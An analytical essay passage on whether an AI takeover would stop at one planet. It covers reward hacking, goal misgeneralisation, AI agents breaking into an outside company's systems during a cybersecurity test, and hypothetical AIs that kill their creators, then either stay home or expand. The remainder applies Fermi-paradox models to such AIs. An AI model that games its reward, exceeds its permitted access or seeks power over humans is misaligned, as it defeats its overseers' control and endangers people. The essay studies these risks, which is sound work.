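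Training can produce an unintended goal when designers reward the wrong thing. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. Its designers rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles to keep scoring. The intended goal would have been complete at the end of the race, but the system could go on collecting points for as long as the game continued.

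A mistaken reward can also make an AI easier to satisfy than its designers intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) mentions an agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes. The number of visible dry tomatoes can't fall below zero, so the agent had reached the best possible result without leaving the garden. An AI that wanted to keep such a result forever might still worry about anyone who could undo it.

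Even when the reward is right, an AI may learn a goal that fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to collect apples and avoid monsters. Shields helped to protect it, and it kept collecting shields in places that had no monsters. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where there were many, and it cut down the forest when it moved to new surroundings.

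### When training can teach a limit

In these examples, the agents learned to gather something useful but not when to stop. One likely reason is that a limit on how much to gather made little difference during training. Suppose that a program never finds more than five keys in any level of its training game. A program that wants every key and a program that wants at most ten would behave the same way and get the same reward. Which goal the program learns then depends on other features of the training method, such as whether it favours simpler rules.

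If all the training tasks need far less than a planet's resources, an AI that would stop at one planet can earn the same rewards as an AI that would take a thousand, so the rewards don't show which kind of AI has been trained.

Training can teach an AI to stop at a limit if the AI often reaches that limit and loses something by passing it. Suppose a program gets one point for each of its first ten paperclips and loses 0.01 points for every clip it makes. A program that stops at ten scores 9.9 and one that makes a hundred scores 9, so training will favour the first. Without the penalty, both score ten, so capping the reward doesn't teach the program to stop. Even with the penalty, the program might learn only to stop making clips, and still collect as much wire as it could find.

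The reward designers choose also may not become the AI's goal. Turner and Tadepalli caution that rewards change how a system behaves during training but don't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. They speculate that different rewards would still produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change the person's priorities. If so, they expect most reward functions to produce advanced AIs that seek power. Thorstad replies that this claim goes well beyond what they have proved and needs a separate argument.

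An advanced AI might not have goals of this kind. According to Bales and colleagues, Carlsmith argues that systems with goals are useful for complicated tasks, so developers may build them deliberately or training may produce them by accident. Eric Drexler thinks people can and should build advanced AI without such goals. A system like that might never conquer a planet, in which case the question of whether it would stop afterwards wouldn't arise. But an AI that plans and wins a war against every rival presumably does have goals.

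### What present systems can show

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that game-playing agents are too simple to be good models of advanced AI. Language models learn from text about almost every area of human knowledge, and they can often tell what people mean. Thorstad tested this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent AI with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer with that goal. It suggested sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider giving people tumours, it answered no and gave moral reasons.

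Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening any chests. It answered that this would be counterproductive, because the game rewarded opening chests. He concludes that no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to being severe enough to lead an AI to disempower humanity.

Thorstad's conversations show that a language model can recognise limits that an instruction doesn't mention. A paperclip maker might likewise understand that its owners want enough clips for an office, not a planet's worth. But a good answer in a short conversation is weak evidence of how a model would act during a long task with real resources, and Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to tell them. Moreover, the unstated limit in Russell's example protects people, so an AI could respect every such limit and still see no reason to leave an uninhabited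 planet alone.

AI agents sometimes go beyond the limited tasks they are given. In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported on agents that had broken into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. This doesn't show that the agents had open-ended goals, because an agent may take extra resources even for a task that it can finish, just as the AI in the 2013 scenario conquers its planet before it stops expanding.

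Researchers can also learn little about a present system's goals from the fact that it stays within its limits. Turner and Tadepalli discuss DQN, an early program that combined reinforcement learning with a neural network. It explores so poorly that it doesn't learn to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, whatever reward its designers attach to the items. A better explorer with the same reward might leave. Similarly, when one of today's AI agents stops after finishing its work, it may not want to continue, it may be unable to, or its operator may have closed the program. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give the agent a real opportunity to continue and make sure it knew how to take it. They can do this safely in a game or with a small budget, but not with a planet's resources.

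Even a reliable estimate of how many AIs have satiable goals would overstate the chance that a conquering AI has such goals, because insatiable AIs are more willing to fight. If they are nine times as likely to fight, as in the earlier example, and training makes nine AIs in ten satiable, a conquering AI is equally likely to be satiable or insatiable.

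## What the absence of visible alien expansion shows

If superintelligent AIs have arisen around other stars, some may have chosen long ago whether to stop or expand. Those that expanded may have left signs we could find, but astronomers have found none so far.

### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. The question is hard to answer because a civilisation that started early could have crossed the galaxy many times by now. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Haqq-Misra and Baum estimate that a civilisation would need between one and 100 million years to spread through the galaxy, whose disc is about ten billion years old.

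Hanson (1998) argued in *The Great Filter* that, since the space near us looks dead, any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically small chance of leading to life that lasts and expands. The Great Filter is whatever makes that chance so small. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson (2010) estimated that the chance per star is probably no more than about one in 10^20, because we can see more than 10^20 stars that are billions of years old and none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation. That figure is the product of the chances of passing many steps, from the origin of life to spaceflight. If a tenth of the Filter, measured in powers of ten, still lies ahead of us, our chance of expanding visibly is less than one in 10^2, or 1%.

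An AI that conquered its planet and then stayed there could be one of those steps, because it would remove the civilisation that built it and put nothing visible in its place.

### Why a hostile AI seems a poor candidate

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a LessWrong post about unfriendly AI (UFAI), argues that hostile AI can't explain why we see no alien civilisations. The Great Filter is whatever stops dead matter from giving rise to lasting life that expands, and an AI that kills its creators and then takes over the galaxy should count as such life. A nuclear war could end a civilisation and leave nothing for a distant astronomer to see, but an expanding AI would be as visible as an expanding civilisation, or would already have reached us.

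The argument assumes that a hostile AI would expand. It doesn't rule out an AI that stops at home, or one that becomes unstable and destroys itself, as *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* proposed. In the comments on that post, the user Coacher wrote that for AI to be the Filter without spreading, it would have to kill its creators, stay where it was, and do both nearly every time anybody built one. Coacher saw no good argument for any of these conditions. A satiable, local goal could account for the first two, since an AI with such a goal might kill its creators for its own safety and then have no use for other planets. The third depends on how many AIs there have been.

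### What an empty sky rules out

Let *N* be the number of AIs that conquered their planets long enough ago, and close enough to us, that we could see them expanding by now. Let *q* be the probability that any one of them expands visibly. If the AIs' choices are independent, the chance that none of them expands is

(1 − *q*)^*N*.

| Chance that each AI expands (*q*) | *N* = 1 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 100 |
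|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10^−10 | 10^−100 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against the combination of many AIs and a high *q*, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Suppose we start by thinking that *N* is equally likely to be 1 or 100, and that *q* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001. The empty sky practically eliminates one of the four combinations, 100 AIs with a *q* of 0.1. The other three then have probabilities of 36%, 32% and 32%. The probability that AIs rarely expand rises from 50% to 68%, and so does the probability that there was only one AI.

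People who are sure of one of these numbers draw a firm conclusion about the other. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, another online post, assumes that we are not unique and infers that something must stop civilisations before they spread. It concludes that AIs which consume resources without limit are not a good reason to worry. Someone equally sure that AIs expand could conclude from the same absence of visible expansion that there are no other AIs.

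When *N* is large, the sky is likely to be empty only if each AI is very unlikely to expand. The user turchin imagined 100,000 AIs whose effects could have reached us by now and thought it implausible that every one would fail before launching probes. Raiden replied that an explanation doesn't have to work in every case, only often enough that our observations aren't incredibly unlikely. With 100,000 AIs, the formula gives an even chance of an empty sky when *q* is about seven in a million.

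But the AIs' choices may not be independent, because they might all stay at home for the same reason. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, include a similar possibility in their calculations, a systematic reason why we fail to detect anyone. If there is a probability *p* that every AI stays at home for a shared reason, the chance of an empty sky becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*N*.

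With *p* at 10%, this can't fall below 10%, however many AIs there are. A shared reason could be physical, such as no probe ever surviving the journey between stars. It's harder to find one in the AIs' goals, which could differ as much as their makers did. The contemplative machines that Rees and Livio imagine would explain an empty sky only if practically all machines were contemplative. Sandberg and colleagues similarly argue that if only 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would still leave much of the paradox in place.

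### Whether there was anybody to build an AI

Sandberg and colleagues think the Fermi paradox comes mostly from overconfidence about how many civilisations there should be. People usually estimate this number with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises, and how many years a civilisation stays detectable. Most people enter one best guess for each factor, which hides how uncertain the product is.

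"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the problem with using a single estimate for each uncertain factor. In its example, the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the middle value of 0.1 for all nine, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10^−44. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few very small factors can make the whole product tiny.

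Nobody knows how often life begins on a suitable planet, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that reasonable estimates could span 200 powers of ten. Before accounting for the lack of visible aliens, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for it raises these chances to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe, depending on which observations they include.

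Their estimates concern detectable civilisations, while *N* is the number of AIs that have conquered a planet. But a civilisation has to build the first AI, so if no other civilisation ever arose within view, *N* is zero and the sky will be empty whatever *q* is. Suppose there is a 99% chance that *N* is zero and a 1% chance that it is 100, with *q* again equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001. The empty sky then raises the probability of the lower *q* from 50% to only 50.2%.

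The absence of visible aliens has the largest effect on the estimates that were already most uncertain. In Sandberg and colleagues' calculations, it lowers the middle estimate for how often life arises by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lowers the middle estimate for how long civilisations last by a factor of at most about two. They conclude that the absence is mainly evidence that life is rare.

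They add that this could change if the fraction of civilisations that become detectable were radically uncertain. They use a range from 1% to 100%. AIs that stop at home would reduce that fraction. If there were a serious possibility that AIs nearly always conquer their civilisations and then settle down, so that only one civilisation in 10^30 ever becomes visible, the empty sky would make that more likely too. We know too little about AI goals to rule this out, but nobody has given a good reason to expect such uniform behaviour.

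### Observers who arrive before the expanders

These calculations assume that we would have been here whatever the AIs did, but nobody can evolve on a planet that an expanding AI has already dismantled. In the 2016 discussion, Coacher suggested that this could explain why the sky looks empty even if AIs always expand. If every AI spreads at nearly the speed of light and kills everyone it reaches, only civilisations that no AI has reached are left to look at the sky.

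The strength of this effect depends on how fast the AI expands. If an AI began expanding a billion years ago, then, ignoring the expansion of the universe, light from the start of its expansion has reached observers within a billion light-years and none further away. At half the speed of light, the AI has taken a sphere with half that radius, or one eighth of the volume, so observers in the other seven eighths could see it. At 99% of the speed of light, it has taken 97% of the volume, and only observers in the remaining 3% could see it.

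So an empty sky is weak evidence against fast expanders. Our own existence might also be evidence against them, since a universe full of early expanders would have room for fewer civilisations like ours. Whether that inference is sound is disputed in anthropics, the study of how to reason from one's own existence as an observer.

The user turchin replied to Coacher that, if this were true, we should find ourselves surprisingly early in the history of the universe. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that we do. The paper assumes that advanced life requires several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take much longer than the planet lasts. The chance of completing *n* steps within a time *T* is then proportional to *T*^*n*. Biologists use the same model for cancer, which typically requires six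 or seven unlikely mutations in one cell.

Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from Earth's history. If there were *e* hard steps during Earth's roughly 5.4 billion habitable years, the steps and the time left over at the end should each last about 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years on average. Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about 1.1 billion more years, which suggests about four steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests about twelve. Their middle estimate is six.

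If advanced life requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce it. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. By one calculation, more than 99% of it will appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

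Hanson and colleagues argue that we arose early because "grabby" civilisations will soon have taken most of the universe. A grabby civilisation expands steadily, visibly changes the space it takes and lasts until another one displaces it. Civilisations can't arise in space that has already been taken, so one that finds the universe around it empty must be early. If we could see a grabby civilisation, it would usually cover far more of our sky than the full Moon. Because we see none, Hanson and colleagues infer that they expand at more than half the speed of light. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

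A satisfied AI would count as "quiet" in this model, along with every civilisation that dies out or never leaves home. With six hard steps and expansion at nearly the speed of light, quiet civilisations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. At half the speed of light, the required ratio is about eight times lower. For us to expect a quiet civilisation in our galaxy today, the ratio would have to exceed ten million to one if such civilisations last only a million years. A satisfied AI might last for billions of years, which would lower the required ratio towards 10,000 to one. If this model is right, satisfied AIs can be common near us only if expansion is extremely rare.

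The case for the model rests largely on humanity having appeared early in the universe's history. If planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, perhaps because flares strip away their atmospheres, our early appearance needs no explanation. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes advanced life must develop much as it did on Earth, while life on ocean worlds, for instance, would avoid many of these dangers. We don't know whether it would. They also assume that grabby civilisations are easy to see, but accept that the changes these civilisations make might be too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case, astronomers might still find faint circular borders in the sky, and the lack of obvious borders would not tell us how fast civilisations expand.

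### Looking for waste heat

If an AI surrounded a star with collectors and ran computers on the power, nearly all the energy would eventually turn into heat, which the collectors would radiate as infrared light. From a distance, the star would look dimmer than expected in visible light and brighter in the infrared. On the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, a civilisation that uses all the energy of its star is Type II, and one that uses all the energy of its galaxy is Type III.

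The largest search for Type III civilisations that Sandberg and colleagues consider is the Ĝ survey, which used data from NASA's infrared telescope WISE. It covered 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. By the (1 − *q*)^*N* formula, the chance of finding none would have been below 5% if more than about three galaxies in 100,000 had contained such a civilisation. Only a small subset of the galaxies surveyed could have had one using more than 50%.

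This is weaker evidence than the size of the survey suggests. Sandberg and colleagues assume a 50% chance that civilisations on this scale are possible at all and a 1% chance that any given civilisation becomes one. The survey then raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy from 52% to 66%. The absence of settlers in our own part of the galaxy raises it to 99.6%, but that result depends on the assumption that expanding civilisations would have arrived here by now, which doesn't apply to AIs that stay at home.

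Astronomers have also searched individual stars. In 2024, a team called Project Hephaistos reported that it had examined about five million stars and found seven, all red dwarfs, whose infrared light could in principle come from a partial swarm of collectors. Radio observations later suggested that dusty background galaxies produced at least some of this light.

The galaxy survey would miss most of the expansion an AI might undertake. It would not have flagged a galaxy in which an AI had surrounded a tenth of the stars, placed a small guard post at every star, or collected raw materials and waited for the universe to cool, as the aestivation hypothesis proposes. We also see a galaxy 500 million light-years away as it was 500 million years ago, and an AI could have filled it since.

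A satisfied AI on one planet would be even harder to find. Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates nearly all of it back into space as heat. If an AI ran its computers on the light falling on its planet, the planet would give off about the same total heat as before. These surveys therefore can't count the AIs that stopped expanding, and without that count nobody can work out what share of AIs expand.

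### Civilisations that end first

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI ends most civilisations before they can settle other planets. Because AI is advancing much faster than spaceflight, a civilisation is likely to face superintelligence while it still depends on one world. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons, and its rapid decisions could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. A superintelligence might also see its creators as a nuisance and release a deadly virus.

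Garrett estimates that a civilisation detectable by radio would last only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for how often life and intelligence arise, the Drake equation gives about one new civilisation per century in our galaxy. One or two would then exist at any time, so it isn't surprising that radio searches have found nobody.

This explains the lack of radio signals better than the lack of expansion. A nuclear war might destroy the AI as well as its creators, but a virus that killed the creators would leave the AI running. Garrett says that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. If one civilisation arose per century, our galaxy would have produced 50 million over five billion years. If all of them left a surviving AI behind, *q* would have to be about one in 70 million for there to be an even chance that none had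 expanded. Even if only one in a thousand left such an AI, *q* would have to be about one in 70,000. Garrett's account therefore works only if the AI almost always perishes with its creators or else stops, as in the 2013 scenario.

The same objection applies to any explanation in which AIs usually stay at home, since a single exception could fill the galaxy. But an exception might fail. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that exponential growth may be unsustainable, so the civilisations that expand fastest might collapse. In a model by Geoffrey Landis, each colony can reach only nearby stars and may decide not to send out colonies of its own, so expansion can die out and leave large regions empty. These ideas lower the chance that any one attempt succeeds, but even if nine in ten failed, *q* would fall only by a factor of ten, which makes little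 difference when there are 50 million civilisations.

### Quiet expansion

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, develops the argument from exceptions by considering civilisations whose AI can run and extend industry in space without constant help from home. He argues that even if most of them chose not to expand, a few would want backups, scientific observations or a safe store for their knowledge, so it is a strong assumption that all of them would refuse. He adds that an expanding AI might be almost invisible.

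He is replying in part to Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that civilisations will leave their major decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire if the main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev accepts this about empires but thinks a rational AI would still want backups. He puts the condition as

*pV* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, *V* is the value it puts on its survival and knowledge, and *c* is the cost of a small programme of probes. Since *c* would be tiny, almost any concern for survival is enough.

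The inequality doesn't determine what a satisfied AI would do. For an AI that cares only about the original paperclips on its planet, the *V* that a distant backup could protect is close to zero, and *c* includes the risk of creating a rival. But Ivliev's argument requires only some AIs to meet the condition, which is much more plausible than all of them meeting it.

He expects expansion by small probes, perhaps 10 kilograms each, that spend most of their time dormant, rarely communicate and make only two or three copies of themselves from local material. They would use a negligible share of any star's light, so no survey for waste heat would notice them. This further weakens the inference from an empty sky. If *v* is the chance that we would notice an expansion, the chance of seeing nothing is (1 − *qv*)^*N*. With 100 AIs, a 90% chance that each expands and a 1% chance that we notice each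 expansion, there is still a 40% chance that we would see nothing.

Ivliev nevertheless concludes that no old civilisation with this ability arose close enough to reach us. He lists three alternatives. Civilisations may expand much more sparsely than expected, their probes may be here but too faint to detect, or some universal rule may forbid even quiet probes. He prefers his own explanation because it doesn't require many independent civilisations to behave alike. But he accepts that small, inactive artefacts could be very hard to detect and that few people have looked for them. If he is right, our failure to find one so far is weak evidence that none came.

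One proposal is to search the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits in the Solar System for alien probes. A single ancient probe would prove that somebody had expanded, even if we can't see signs of it elsewhere. If a thorough search found nothing, quiet expansion would become less likely, but we still couldn't tell whether the galaxy was empty or had many AIs that stayed on their home planets once they were satisfied.
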